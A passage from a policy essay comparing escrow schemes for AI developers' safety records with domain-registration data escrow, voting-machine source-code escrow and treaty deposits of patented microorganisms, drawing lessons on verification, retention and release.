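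Anthropic's reason for secrecy should also weaken with time. AI research moves quickly, so data that could help a competitor in 2026 will probably be of mostly historical interest by 2032. An escrow agent could hold the full evidence and release it on a fixed date, which would protect the company while the secret is still valuable and let others check METR's work afterwards. The FRONTIER Act permits redactions to protect trade secrets and lets an official challenge one as too broad, but it never requires a redaction that was proper when published to be lifted.

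### Private verifiers or government examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, objects to the bill's reliance on private verifiers and argues that government examiners should come first. There is a strong case for that order. A developer that can choose among several IVOs may prefer one known for being easy to satisfy, and an IVO that wants to keep its client has a reason to earn that reputation, while a government examiner does not need repeat business. The government would also need expert staff under either system, because the Under Secretary's office has to judge whether each applicant's methods are adequate, and people who can do that could probably examine a developer themselves.

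Supporters of the bill answer by pointing to how fast the technology changes. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising legislative proposal so far for governing the risks of frontier AI. He praises it for licensing organizations to assess developers' safety frameworks instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organization that welcomed the bill, similarly argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods while the government held them all to one public standard and revoked the license of any whose work proved inadequate.

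This is a better argument against fixed technical standards than against government examiners, who could also change their methods from year to year. The point about competition is stronger. A single government office may settle into one way of testing and would have to compete with AI companies for the same specialists. Several verifiers working separately are more likely to notice what one method misses.

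The threat of revocation is less reassuring than Fathom suggests, because catastrophes are rare and a careless verifier could approve weak safeguards for years before a failure exposed it. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order a further assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. A few surprise checks a year might do more to keep verifiers honest than the small chance of being exposed by a disaster. But reproducing a finding requires the evidence behind it, so this remedy depends on the same loosely worded duty to keep supporting materials.

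Government examiners would help preserve records, because their working papers would already belong to the government and would not disappear with a private firm. But developers may be slower to volunteer a damaging file to an examiner who can act on it immediately. Any examiner, public or private, who has approved a model also has a judgment to defend if the model later causes harm. An escrow agent that never assessed the developer would have no such judgment to defend, which is a good reason to keep examination and escrow separate even if the same official licenses both.

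## Domain-name registration data: routine deposits with approved agents

Since 2007, the domain-name industry has used escrow agents that hold companies' records without assessing the companies themselves. Companies that sell domain names deposit their customer records at least once a week, and the agent checks the files. The scheme is a useful model for AI because deposits start long before anything goes wrong, although customer records are among the simplest to hold.

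Someone who wants a name such as example.com buys it from a registrar, which acts as a retailer. The registrar reports the sale to a registry, the organization that keeps the master list of names with a particular ending. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, has contracts with both. In 2007, some registries also kept the owners' details, but the registry for .com, the most common ending, did not (Neylon, 2007, *ICANN – Data Escrow Implementation*). If a registrar failed, a bakery that depended on its .com name for its website and email might have been unable to show that it owned the name.

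### The failure of RegisterFly

ICANN's contract with registrars had required them to escrow these records since at least 2000, as John Levine complained in a mailing-list post quoted in Fergie's *Re: Interesting new dns failures* (2007). The contract left the schedule to ICANN, which published draft rules in November 2001. Those rules never took effect, according to a note on ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow* (2001), and the duty was not put into practice until 2007.

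Then RegisterFly, a registrar with offices in New Jersey, began to collapse. According to CircleID, a news site for the internet industry, at least 75,000 registrations were "lost" in January 2007 alone. On February 21 ICANN sent a breach notice and demanded the customer records. Six days later it sent two employees to RegisterFly's offices to get them, but by early March it had received only some of the records (ICANN 2007). ICANN (2007) said that a lawsuit over who owned RegisterFly may have hindered a sale of the customer data.

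ICANN ended RegisterFly's accreditation on March 31. On May 9 it obtained a contempt order because RegisterFly had still not handed over complete records, according to ICANN's summary of the litigation. GoDaddy, another registrar, agreed to take over RegisterFly's domain names on May 29, more than three months after ICANN's first demand. ICANN had a contractual right to inspect and copy the records, which no official has under California's SB 53. But that right was of little use while RegisterFly had the only copy.

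ICANN began looking for an escrow agent that month. It chose Iron Mountain, a company that stores records for other businesses, and in November it published criteria for approving other agents.

### One deposit, step by step

ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024* (2024) describes the process in detail. A newer version replaced it in August 2025, with changes that ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Program* page attributes to a new data policy, the rules on billing contacts and an updated encryption standard. A small registrar's weekly deposit works like this:

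1. The registrar exports a table with one row for each domain name and columns for the required details, such as the owner's name and contact information. If it sells a privacy service that hides owners from the public, it must add the real customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. It should not include anything that the rules don't ask for.
2. It computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file and lists the hashes in a separate text file.
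3. It compresses the files, encrypts them so that only the agent can read them, and adds a digital signature that shows who sent them.
4. It uploads everything over a secure connection. It may send a disc or USB drive only if ICANN authorizes it.
5. The agent's software verifies the signature, decrypts the files and checks that the hashes match. It then looks for missing fields, duplicate names, and malformed domain names, email addresses and phone numbers. Each fault has a numbered error code, and a single bad row fails the whole deposit.
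6. Within 24 hours the agent tells ICANN whether the deposit was valid, defective or missing. It works with the registrar to fix any problem.

Registrars with at least 100,000 registration-years of business in a quarter also send a file of newly added names on the other days of the week. This daily file may leave out changes to existing records, so a customer's new address might not reach the agent until the next full deposit.

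Registries have a similar duty. They send a full deposit every Sunday and either a full deposit or a file of changes on other days, by 23:59 UTC, according to *Data Escrow* (2025), a compliance statement from the current round of applications for new domain endings. Under the registry agreement that ICANN (2026) approved in March, the operator of a new ending has 14 days after the ending goes live to comply with the escrow rules. According to an ICANN (2007) report on registry escrow, the agent destroyed the decrypted copy of a deposit after checking it so that it could not read the data later. An AI developer might accept inspection of its deposits more readily on those terms.

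The checks test the format of the data thoroughly, but they cannot establish that the contents are true. A row that falsely lists the owner as John Smith, with a correctly formed email address that nobody reads, will pass.

### How ICANN approves and pays agents

The table combines ICANN's *RDE Third Party Provider Approval Criteria* (2007) with the contract terms in the 2024 specifications.

| Subject | What ICANN requires of an approved agent |
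|---|---|
| Independence | No shared ownership, management or staff with a registrar whose data it holds |
| Experience | Five years of commercial escrow work in the past ten, some of which similar work can replace; two years of technology escrow in the past three |
| Past conduct | No felonies or crimes of dishonesty in ten years, and no liability for losing or leaking data |
| Finances | $1 million of liability insurance and $250,000 in liquid capital |
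| Security | Locked and monitored storage, open only to authorized staff |
| Location | At least two storage sites in different regions |
| Technical ability | Equipment that can decrypt deposits and run ICANN's checking scripts |
| Contract | A standard agreement with ICANN and the registrar; ICANN may audit the agent's records and systems |

An applicant also needed a registrar to affirm that it would hire the applicant once approved, and ICANN could inspect the premises. The criteria do not include a trial recovery, in which the agent would show that someone else could run a registrar from its files. The financial thresholds are low because a stolen deposit would give the thief only a customer list. An agent holding test results like Larkfield's, with instructions for growing a virus, would need much better security and insurance.

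The independence rule covers links between an agent and its depositors, but not competition between them. The founder of a company applying to run the domain ending .secure once accused NCC Group, an escrow provider, of taking her ideas after a sales call about escrow led to investment talks. The trade journalist Kevin Murphy (2023) reported on Domain Incite that NCC's subsidiary, which was applying for the same ending, called the allegation "completely ridiculous". The dispute involved no escrowed data. But a cloud company that both trains AI models and stores a rival's safety records would pose the same problem, and a rule against shared ownership would not prevent it.

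Registrars can choose among five agents. ICANN pays for one, DENIC, a subsidiary of the organization that runs Germany's .de names. Registrars have to pay for the other four, three of which are Chinese and one Russian. Murphy reports that the vast majority choose the free option, so one company holds most of the records. ICANN was paying the previous provider, NCC, $800,000 a year. Registries have a separate list of approved agents, and ICANN's *Registry Data Escrow* page showed eight in 2024.

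Where the data is stored has also caused trouble. In 2015, after Europe's top court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, about 20 European registrars told ICANN that they could no longer legally use Iron Mountain and asked ICANN to pay for a European agent as well. DENIC now lets registrars choose storage in Europe or North America, according to ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Agent Transition Resources*.

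If ICANN withdraws an agent's approval, the affected registrars have at least 60 days to choose another. The FRONTIER Act has no handover of this kind. ICANN's rule is easy to apply because a registrar can send the new agent a complete, current copy of its table. Even so, the planned move from NCC to DENIC took from July 2023 to November 2024. With AI records, someone would also have to move years of old deposits and check that they had arrived intact.

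ICANN sets the rules, approves the agents, pays the most popular one and is the main party entitled to open the deposits. When it first sought an agent, ICANN (2007) specified that the provider would act as ICANN's agent and not as an "escrow agent", though everyone called the service escrow. Registrars have little reason to object, since ICANN wants the data only to keep customers' names working. An AI developer would have more to fear from a regulator with the same powers, because the regulator could use what it found in the deposits to punish the developer.

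ICANN can impose the scheme without a statute because companies need its accreditation to register .com and similar names directly. AI developers do not depend on any private body in this way, so a scheme binding all of them would probably need legislation.

### When ICANN opens a deposit

ICANN becomes entitled to the records when it terminates a registrar's accreditation or the accreditation expires without renewal. ICANN sends the agent a digitally signed email, and the agent must release the data within 24 hours. The agent decrypts the files and re-encrypts them so that only ICANN can read them. ICANN may use them, or let another registrar use them, only to keep the service going during the transition. The agent may also release a deposit at any other time if ICANN and the registrar agree.

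ICANN then picks another registrar to take over the names. ICANN's *Bulk Transfers* page lists 17 terminated registrars whose names moved this way between 2017 and 2023. For one of them, Pheenix, the release succeeded technically but the result was still disappointing. Pheenix specialized in registering names as they expired. It stopped responding to ICANN in May 2020 and lost its accreditation in June 2021, when ICANN sought a new registrar for about 6,500 registrations (ICANN, 2021).

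EnCirca, the registrar that took over Pheenix's domain names, found that the escrowed data was "often devoid of any identifying ownership information". Many owners had used a privacy service, and Pheenix had not deposited their real names. EnCirca had to ask customers to prove their ownership with receipts or bank statements, and it expected many domain names to go unclaimed.

EnCirca had met this problem before, when it took over the names of 49 shell registrars belonging to Pheenix in 2018. TheDomains' *An Update on Pheenix* (2019) includes a comment from Thomas Barrett explaining that the real owners' details were missing for many of those names too. Nobody had fixed the defect by the time Pheenix itself failed. The escrow agent could hardly have noticed it, because a row with a privacy service's details in the owner's columns would look complete.

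An agent could also destroy a deposit before ICANN is entitled to it. Under the 2024 specifications, the agents that registrars pay for must keep deposits for at least a year and then destroy them, unless the registrar agrees to a longer period. Pheenix's termination came thirteen months after it went silent. If a registrar stopped depositing on the day it went silent and its case took as long, such an agent would have destroyed the last deposit before ICANN could claim it. A scheme for AI records could avoid this by suspending destruction as soon as a deposit is missed.

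Courts can also delay a release. Net 4 India had more than 70,000 names under generic endings such as .com at the end of 2020, and its customers were struggling to renew or transfer them (Murphy, 2021). ICANN's *An Update for Net 4 India Registrants* (2021) reports more than 8,000 complaints and requests for help. ICANN issued three breach notices and announced that the accreditation would end on March 13, 2021. The official handling Net 4 India's insolvency asked an Indian court to stop the termination. ICANN could not start transferring the names until April 28 (ICANN, 2021). In the meantime, it asked registries not to delete names that customers had been unable to renew. An AI scheme that released records when a developer became insolvent could face a similar delay, so the law creating it would have to specify whether an insolvency court could block the release.

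### Missed and defective deposits

Registrars sometimes miss deposits. Escrow was one of three subjects that accounted for most of the notices ICANN's compliance staff sent to registrars in June 2025 (ICANN, 2025). The ICANN compliance dashboard for December 2025 shows 57 new complaints about registrar escrow and 35 closed before a first notice. These figures don't show what share of deposits fail, and a complaint may concern only a late file.

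A registrar that persistently fails to make proper deposits can lose its accreditation. In 2011 ICANN threatened to terminate the accreditation of Samjung Data Service, a small South Korean registrar, mainly for not depositing data on schedule and in the right format. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* reports that ICANN terminated IPIP Inc. in August 2026 for several unresolved breaches, including missing escrow deposits and unpaid fees. Losing accreditation is a far heavier penalty for a registrar than a $1 million fine would be for a large AI developer.

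But termination penalizes the company just when its customers need the missing data. Murphy (2026) reports that when ICANN terminated 0101 Internet in January, the registrar's alleged failure to make deposits complicated the transfer of about 1,200 names. Registrars that stop paying fees and answering emails often stop depositing too, so the agent's records may be worst for the companies most likely to fail.

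A contractor can also interrupt deposits. Domain Incite reported that in 2024 the company running the technical systems for .nowruz and four other domain endings had a dispute with their registry and gradually switched off its services, including the escrow deposits. Missing registry deposits are one reason ICANN can bring in an emergency operator, but here it acted because the public lookup service had gone down.

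ICANN has also used escrow agents as a source of evidence about companies that are still operating. It analyzed information from the agents alongside registries' own documents in an audit of 21 registries published in January 2026, according to CADE's *ICANN releases January 2026 audit report on gTLD registry compliance* (2026). Of the scheme's uses, this is the closest to what an auditor of AI developers would want.

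### What depends on the data being simple

The automatic checks work because every registrar deposits the same kind of table. A program can reject a row that lists no domain owner, but it cannot tell whether the minutes of a safety meeting leave out an objection. For an AI developer's deposit, software could check little more than whether each expected file had arrived, opened properly and matched its hash. Cryptographic methods can show more about some large files, such as model weights, but not about minutes or emails.

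The registry also has an independent list of the names each registrar manages, so someone could compare that list with the registrar's deposit and find any missing rows. Nobody outside an AI developer has a list of all the tests it ran, so if the developer left the most damaging transcripts out of its deposit, the agent would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Storing registration data is cheap because the files are small. ICANN's rules split tables into files of about one gigabyte, enough for roughly a million rows. A single checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fill 2,000 such files, and a developer saves many checkpoints during training.

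Agents can also destroy old deposits because the latest table replaces the earlier ones. A new registrar needs to know who owns a name today, whereas an investigator of an AI incident may need to know what a log contained three years ago and whether anyone has changed it since. If a registrar's deposit is defective, its customers may still have receipts, but the public has no similar records it could use to reconstruct an AI developer's internal tests.

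The fixed schedule and the 24-hour report depend much less on the type of data. An agent can notice that nothing arrived on Friday without understanding what the files contain. To copy this for AI, a regulator would have to specify which files a developer owed each week. Some of the most important files, such as the logs of an unexpected incident, are not produced on a schedule. The regulator could require those within a fixed number of days after the event, but the agent would not know a deposit was due unless someone told it about the event.

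## Voting-machine source code: state-approved holders and limited inspection

A voting-machine maker risks more by opening its files than a domain registrar does. Its source code is a trade secret, and it might lose its contracts if an outsider read the code and found a flaw. Several US states still require makers to deposit their code in escrow. In California, a state official certifies the private company that holds the code, so the state's rules are a close working model for certified escrow agents in AI.

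The California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* gives four reasons for the deposit: it protects the integrity of elections, records every version of the code, records everyone who applied to see it, and lets a county keep its machines running if the maker stops maintaining them. Ordinary software escrow exists for the last of these reasons, but the records of versions and requests are more useful to an investigator.

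### What California requires

California counties may not use a voting system unless its source code is in an approved escrow facility. Under the California Elections Code's *Procedures for Certification of Voting Systems*, the deposit must be made within 10 business days of the Secretary of State approving the system. It must contain the code for each component and instructions detailed enough for "a neutral third party" to build exactly the program that runs on the machines. The laboratory that tested the system sends the deposit directly to the facility.

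Because the laboratory sends the code directly to escrow, the maker cannot submit one version for testing and deposit another. ICANN's scheme lacks this protection because each registrar exports its own table. An AI law could copy California by having an auditor or IVO send the escrow agent everything it received from a developer, including test transcripts it never cited.

Under the regulations, the escrow company must list what it receives but need not verify the content. The Secretary of State may audit a deposit to verify it. Once a county has used the code in an election, nobody may alter the deposit. A modified version needs a new escrow, and the old one must stay in place for as long as the law requires other records of that election to be kept. This retention rule suits investigators much better than ICANN's practice of letting agents destroy old deposits after a year.

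An applicant for certification submits its operating procedures, and the Secretary has 30 working days from receiving a complete application to decide. These are the main rules for holders:

- **Ownership:** The escrow company, its officers and its directors may have no "direct or indirect financial interest(s)" in the maker, and the maker may have none in the escrow company. Even owning the maker's shares as an investment counts.
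- **Security:** The facility must be in California, restrict access to the code and have backup systems for power cuts and natural disasters.
- **Storage:** Humidity must stay between 35 and 45 percent and temperature between 60 and 72 degrees Fahrenheit. Each deposit needs its own container, away from magnetic fields.
- **Staff:** The regulations set no qualifications or background checks, and the ban on financial interests does not mention ordinary employees.
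- **Reporting:** The company must send the state a copy of every escrow agreement within 10 days of signing.

The storage rules are good for keeping a disc readable but would do little against a skilled hacker, and the regulations do not mention encryption. The regulations also lack ICANN's requirements for insurance, experience and a clean criminal record. State inspectors may arrive unannounced, but certification never expires, so a careless holder could stay certified for years if nobody inspected.

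The Secretary must give 30 days' written notice to the escrow company, the facility and the makers that use it before withdrawing the facility's approval. The facility has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must announce the result within five days after it. If the Secretary orders the code moved to another facility, the escrow company has 24 hours to comply. But a month's notice gives a dishonest holder time to tamper with a deposit, so a scheme for AI records might move the files before the hearing.

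### Opening a deposit in California

The regulations allow access in three situations: under a court order in an investigation or prosecution, when a holder cannot or will not look after the code properly, and when the Secretary audits a deposit. The court order must name each person who will read the code and whoever is responsible for preventing tampering. The statute is broader, giving the Secretary "reasonable access" during an investigation, to check that a machine's software matches the approved version, or for any other purpose the Secretary's election duties require.

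A county has a weaker position. If it demands the code because the maker has stopped maintaining the machines, the escrow company must keep the deposit closed if the maker sends a sworn statement that the release condition has not occurred. An AI developer with the same right could stall an investigation by disputing that an incident was serious enough to require release.

California used its access power in 2007, when Secretary of State Debra Bowen was reviewing the state's voting systems. Election Systems & Software (ES&S) refused to supply the code for InkaVote Plus, the system used in Los Angeles County, so Bowen wrote to the code's escrow agent, Iron Mountain, to request it. According to Government Technology's *California Secretary of State Moves To*, this was apparently the first time any Secretary of State had been forced to request a company's code from escrow. ICANN chose Iron Mountain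 to hold registrars' data the same year.

ES&S eventually supplied code, but The BRAD BLOG, a site that campaigned on election security, reported that the code's version numbers differed from those of the escrowed copy. Without the deposit, Bowen's staff would have had nothing to compare it with. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* page shows that Bowen withdrew approval of ES&S's system in August 2007, published reports on its code and security in October, and approved it again, with conditions, in January 2008. According to Friedman's *Testers for CA Secretary of State Finds LA County's ES&S E-Voting System*, testers had found the system vulnerable to hacking and fraud.

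### North Carolina and the Diebold dispute

North Carolina adopted a stricter law in August 2005, after machines lost more than 4,500 ballots in the 2004 election. The current text of the state's *Voting systems* statute requires makers to deposit "all software that is relevant to functionality, setup, configuration, and operation" with an independent agent approved by the State Board of Elections. The maker must also list the software's programmers. Its chief executive must swear that the escrowed code is the code in use and must ensure that this remains true. Willfully breaking these duties is a felony, and so is changing the code on a working system without telling the Board. Each violation can also bring a civil penalty of up to $100,000.

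The Board or an independent expert must review the code for security and legal compliance before certifying a system. A companion section of North Carolina law also gives access to the escrowed material to the state's technology department, the county buying the machines and the state chairs of the recognized political parties. Each may appoint up to three people to examine it, none of whom may be a business competitor of the maker. If the maker goes bankrupt or stops repairing the software, the escrow agent gives the code to the county.

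Letting the party chairs inspect the code is clever, because each has a strong motive to find a flaw that might help the other side and has no voting-machine business that would profit from the maker's secrets. A scheme for AI records could admit readers with similar motives, such as an insurer that would have to pay for an accident.

Diebold Election Systems, a large maker, objected that it could not comply because its machines relied on an operating system, drivers and other programs that belonged to other companies. In October 2005 the Board told makers to escrow all "available" software and explain what was missing. But Diebold argued in its *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Motion to Intervene* that the statute said "all software", and that a company relying on the Board's narrower wording might still be committing a felony. Diebold sued on November 4 and that day obtained a temporary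 order protecting it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, intervened on behalf of Joyce McCloy, a local activist. Later that month the judge dismissed Diebold's case and told the company to follow the law or face liability, according to EFF's *E-Voting Company Forced to Comply with Election Transparency Laws*. The Board nevertheless certified Diebold and two competitors, ES&S and Sequoia, on December 1. EFF sued the Board, alleging that it had neither obtained nor reviewed the companies' code. The court denied EFF's motion, but Diebold still had to withdraw because it had not escrowed its code, EFF reported. Sequoia also withdrew, leaving ES&S as the state's only supplier, according to Computerwoche's *Vendor pulls e-voting systems from certification in US state*.

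Diebold probably did have trouble escrowing other companies' code, although McCloy claimed that it had done so in Georgia (*Diebold Crisis*). Diebold offered to help rewrite the law so that every maker could comply. EFF replied that the law existed to ensure accurate counts, whether or not every maker could meet it. California's statute is now more practical and requires third-party software only if it is "available and able to be disclosed". An AI developer would have the same problem with licensed training data or a supplier's software. A good deposit rule would require the developer to list each missing item and its owner, so that an investigator could ask the owner for it.

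### Whether the deposited code ran on the machines

Reading escrowed code tells inspectors about an election only if the voting machines ran that code. North Carolina relies on an oath by the vendor's chief executive and the threat of prosecution to prevent a mismatch. Investigators in Florida had to physically examine the machines to check whether the code matched.

In November 2006, 18,412 of the 142,532 ballots cast in Sarasota County (13%) recorded no vote in a race for Congress that was decided by 369 votes. The rate was 2% to 6% in the district's other counties, which raised suspicion about Sarasota's ES&S touchscreen machines. A team led by Florida State University read the source code and unanimously concluded, in *Software Review and Security Analysis of the ES&S iVotronic 8.0.1.2 Voting Machine*, that the firmware, the program stored in each machine, had not caused the missing votes.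 But this conclusion depended on the machines having run a program built from that code.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested this for a congressional task force. Its acting chief technologist, Barkakati (2008), in *Elections*, described the work:

1. ES&S rebuilt the firmware from a sealed copy of the escrowed source code while GAO staff watched. The result was identical to the firmware that Florida had certified and kept.
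2. GAO selected a random sample of 115 of the 1,499 machines used in the election. An earlier state team had checked only six.
3. Testers opened each machine, removed the memory chip and copied its firmware to a computer. They compared the copy with the certified firmware, using both a file-comparison program and a hash. All 115 matched.

If more than 60 of the machines had run different firmware, a random sample of 115 would have missed all of them less than 1% of the time. GAO could therefore be 99% confident that at least 1,439 machines had the certified version.

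The check left some doubt, because as many as 60 machines could still have had a different program installed, and GAO examined the machines a year after the election, when some had already been used in later ones. ES&S also did the rebuild at its own site, with its own tools. A corrupted tool could in theory have added the same hidden change to both the original and the rebuilt version, which is a good reason for a neutral party to repeat the build elsewhere. A match also shows only which program was installed, so GAO tested whether it worked by casting 224 ballots on ten machines, which recorded them all correctly. GAO could not recreate election day or rule out that a confusing ballot layout had led voters to skip the race.

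An inspector could check an AI model by comparing the weights running on the developer's servers with a hash commitment made at deposit. But the developer can replace those weights overnight, whereas GAO could still open voting machines that officials had locked away since the election. ES&S could also rebuild its firmware from source code during a single visit, while rebuilding a frontier model from its data and code would mean repeating most of an enormously expensive training run.

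### Trade secrets and a four-year wait in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's election commission holds the escrowed code itself, and state law lets each party to a recount appoint people to inspect it. Jill Stein's presidential campaign asked to appoint inspectors in December 2016, during the state's recount.

The campaign wanted to search the code for security weaknesses and test whether someone could exploit them, which it first estimated would take 145 person-weeks. ES&S and Dominion, which made the machines, proposed running test ballots through them without showing anyone the code. The Wisconsin Elections Commission's *Final Commission Decision*, from March 2018, rejected both plans and allowed 12 people to read the code for three weeks at a secure site, using approved analysis tools, while the makers' representatives watched. The campaign could also run test ballots and see the machines' audit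 logs, but could not test the code for security flaws. The commission reasoned that the law was about whether the machines had counted accurately, and that a hypothetical weakness had no bearing on that.

The commission's ruling seems too narrow, because the counting code could look accurate even if someone had exploited a weakness to change the totals. But the commission also had evidence from the recount, in which officials counted about 58% of the ballots by hand. The ruling is more worrying as a precedent for AI, where an investigator may need to run a model in new ways to find out why it misbehaved.

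ES&S then went to court to stop the campaign from publishing any opinion based on the inspection, arguing that public comment would reduce the value of its trade secrets. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals held in *Dominion Voting Systems, Inc. v. Wisconsin Elections Commission* (2020) that the reviewers had to protect proprietary information but could publish their opinions. The state supreme court declined to take the case. By then nearly four years had passed, and Green Pages, a Green Party publication, reported that the litigation had prevented an inspection before the 2020 election.

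Trade secrets can also leak from places other than the escrow facility. Free Speech For People (2025), an advocacy group, says that allies of Donald Trump obtained election software in several places in 2021 and 2022 with the help of election insiders. It argues that elections should rest on evidence the public can verify without trusting software. Wisconsin has some evidence of this kind from an audit, which found that machines had not miscounted a single vote in the 2024 election (Bauer, *Audit of Trump's 2024 victory in Wisconsin finds not a single voting*). Auditors can check a machine's totals against paper ballots without seeing its code.

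## Patented microorganisms: depositaries recognized by treaty

California certifies escrow companies only for its own elections. AI developers release models in many countries, and if each country required them to deposit records with its own escrow agent, thieves could target dozens of copies. Inventors of useful microbes once faced a similar demand, but since 1980 a treaty has let them deposit a sample with one recognized institution and rely on that deposit in every member country.

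A patent gives an inventor a monopoly for a limited time, typically 20 years, in return for explaining how to make and use the invention. The explanation has to be good enough for another specialist to repeat the work, but a biologist can't grow a bacterium from a description of it. In the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals' *Application of Alexander D. Argoudelis* (1970), four American inventors had found two new antibiotics made by a strain of *Streptomyces* bacteria, but could not explain in writing how someone else could find the same strain in nature. About three months before applying for the patent, they had deposited two cultures of it in a public collection, and the court accepted the cultures as making up for what the written description lacked. A German court had approved the practice in 1967, according to the patent attorney Michelle Henderson (2002), in *International Harmonization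 Brought About by the American Inventor's Protection Act*.

The European Patent Office (2010) requires a deposit only if the public cannot already obtain the organism and a written description would not let a specialist reproduce the invention. DNA sequencing has made written descriptions much better, and *Is depositing better than sequencing* (2016), a post on the patent-law blog IPKat, joked that deposits had gone out of fashion. But growing a frozen culture is still far easier than building a living cell from its sequence.

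AI models have a similar problem, because an outsider could not reproduce a model's behavior even from a developer's long description of its architecture, training and test results.

### How an institution gains and loses recognition

Countries adopted the Budapest Treaty in April 1977, and it came into force in August 1980. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, administers the treaty and publishes its text. Under that text, any member country that allows or requires deposits of microorganisms for patent purposes must accept a deposit made with any "international depositary authority". It must also accept the authority's word on the date of the deposit and on whether a sample came from the deposited organism. A single deposit is valid in more than 90 countries, according to Mondaq's *Brazil promulgates the Budapest Treaty*.

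An institution cannot apply for this status itself. The country where it is located sends WIPO a declaration that the institution meets the treaty's requirements and will continue to meet them. It must:

- have a continuous existence;
- have the staff and facilities to keep organisms alive and uncontaminated, with safeguards against losing them;
- be impartial and objective, and serve every depositor on the same conditions;
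- test whether deposits are alive, and issue receipts;
- keep deposits secret;
- supply samples promptly to people entitled to them.

The institution may be a government agency or a private body. Unlike ICANN's rules for escrow agents, the treaty does not require insurance or a minimum amount of capital. WIPO checks that the declaration is complete and then publishes it, but the treaty does not require WIPO to inspect the laboratory. The quality of the holder therefore depends on the country that vouches for it. Indonesia's government used this process for the Indonesian Culture Collection, writing to WIPO in July 2024 and again in January 2026, according to WIPO's *Budapest Notification No. 378*.

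WIPO's *International Depositary Authorities under Article 7 of the Budapest Treaty* (2025) lists 52 authorities in 27 countries. The Indonesian collection, announced on WIPO's *Budapest System* news page in February 2026, is the 53rd. European countries, counting Russia, have 31 of the 53, including seven in the United Kingdom. Asia has 13, the Americas six, Australia two and Africa one, in Morocco.

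Removing an authority against its own government's wishes is slow. Another member country must give its reasons to the government that vouched for the authority, and that government has six months to fix the problem. If the complaint goes ahead, the assembly of member countries normally considers it six to eight months later. Removal requires a two-thirds majority and takes effect three months after the vote. The assembly can also limit an authority to certain kinds of organism. An AI scheme could similarly let an agent keep holding logs after it had proved unfit to guard model weights. The government that vouched for the authority can withdraw its declaration much more simply, and must do so if its assurances no longer hold.

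I expect formal complaints to be rare, because a country that complains about another's laboratory risks complaints about its own. ICANN and California's Secretary of State can act directly against a bad holder without inviting such retaliation.

### One sample from deposit to release

Suppose a Spanish company finds a bacterium that makes a new antibiotic. In March 2027 it sends a culture to the Spanish Type Culture Collection, one of Spain's two authorities. In an enclosed signed statement, the company explains how to grow and store the organism, mentions any known danger to health or the environment, and promises not to withdraw the deposit. It doesn't have to identify the species and can use a laboratory code number as the name.

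The date of deposit is the day the culture arrives. The collection then tests whether the culture is alive, which takes two to five days for most bacteria but up to a month for some viruses, according to WIPO's *General Requirements for Deposit and Furnishing of Samples*. If it is dead, the company must send another and gets the later date. This can ruin a European application, because the European Patent Office requires the deposit by the day of filing and does not let applicants fix a missed deposit later. American courts have been more forgiving. In the Federal Circuit's *In Re Robert L. Lundak* (1985), the inventor made his deposit at a recognized depositary seven days after filing, and the court excused the delay because colleagues at a university had held the material in the meantime.

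The collection then issues a receipt with a number, and the company cites that number in its patent application. The collection must not tell outsiders even that the deposit exists until they become entitled to a sample.

Under the treaty's regulations, published by WIPO, the collection must store the bacterium for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest request for a sample. The Spanish deposit would therefore last until March 2057 at the earliest, and a request in 2055 would extend it to 2060. Neither the company nor the collection can cancel the deposit, even if the company abandons its patent application. The depositor pays a single fee at the start to cover the whole period. In March 2026 Spain reported that the collection charges €850 for storage, or less than €30 a year over 30 years, according to a notice in *Budapest Treaty on the International Recognition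 of the Deposit of Microorganisms* on Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Storing AI checkpoints would cost far more, but an AI scheme could also require a single payment at the start, so that the escrow agent would still have money to look after a developer's files if the developer went bankrupt.

The tests show only that the bacteria are alive, and do not confirm that they are the right bacteria. Many collections grow their own copies for distribution and ask the depositor to check them, but the treaty does not oblige the depositor to do it. A rival may check later, because a sample that does not make the antibiotic gives the rival good grounds to attack the patent. With confidential AI records, there might be no such rival for decades, so someone would have to be assigned to check them.

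To get a sample, a requester needs either the depositor's permission or a certificate from a patent office. In the United States, the requester fills in a form and has a patent official sign it before sending it to the depositary, according to the Department of Agriculture's *Accessing Patented Seed or Plant Material from an International Depositary Authority*. WIPO's guide explains that patent offices handle certification because no laboratory can be expected to know the patent law of every country. Patent offices may send depositaries lists of granted patents whose samples anyone can have, but few do, and depositaries often still have to find out for themselves whether a patent exists.

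AI escrow could divide the work in the same way. A regulator or court could decide whether an incident justified opening a developer's records and send the escrow agent a certificate, and the agent would only have to verify that it was authentic. A depositary must promptly tell the depositor who has received a sample, but this rule should change for AI escrow, because a developer that learned during an investigation which files the investigators had opened could guess what they suspected.

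### If the sample dies or the depositary closes

When a depositary can no longer supply living samples, it must tell the depositor, who has three months to send a replacement. The replacement keeps the original deposit date if the organism was alive in every earlier test. The depositor signs a statement that the new organism is the same as the old one, and if anyone disputes this, who has to prove it depends on national law.

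This remedy would be easier to apply to AI records and also more dangerous. A hash commitment could prove that a replacement file was identical to the lost one, which is much better evidence than a signature. But an inventor wants the replacement to succeed because the patent may depend on it, whereas an AI developer might be relieved to lose an incriminating log. The escrow agent would therefore need to keep a second copy elsewhere instead of relying on the depositor.

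If a depositary closes or stops doing its job, the government that vouched for it must ensure "to the fullest extent possible" that the samples and their files move promptly to another authority. The new authority tests the organisms again, issues new receipts and records the old deposit numbers. Depositors can also pay to have an extra sample sent to an authority of their choice. WIPO warns in its guide that these measures don't absolutely guarantee a transfer, so a depositor should ask whether its samples are included.

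Even so, the rule is much stronger than anything in the FRONTIER Act, because it makes a government responsible, and governments rarely cease to exist. It also covers temporary and partial failures. In March 2026, for example, Spain gave notice that its collection had temporarily stopped accepting some genetically modified organisms.

### Release to an independent expert

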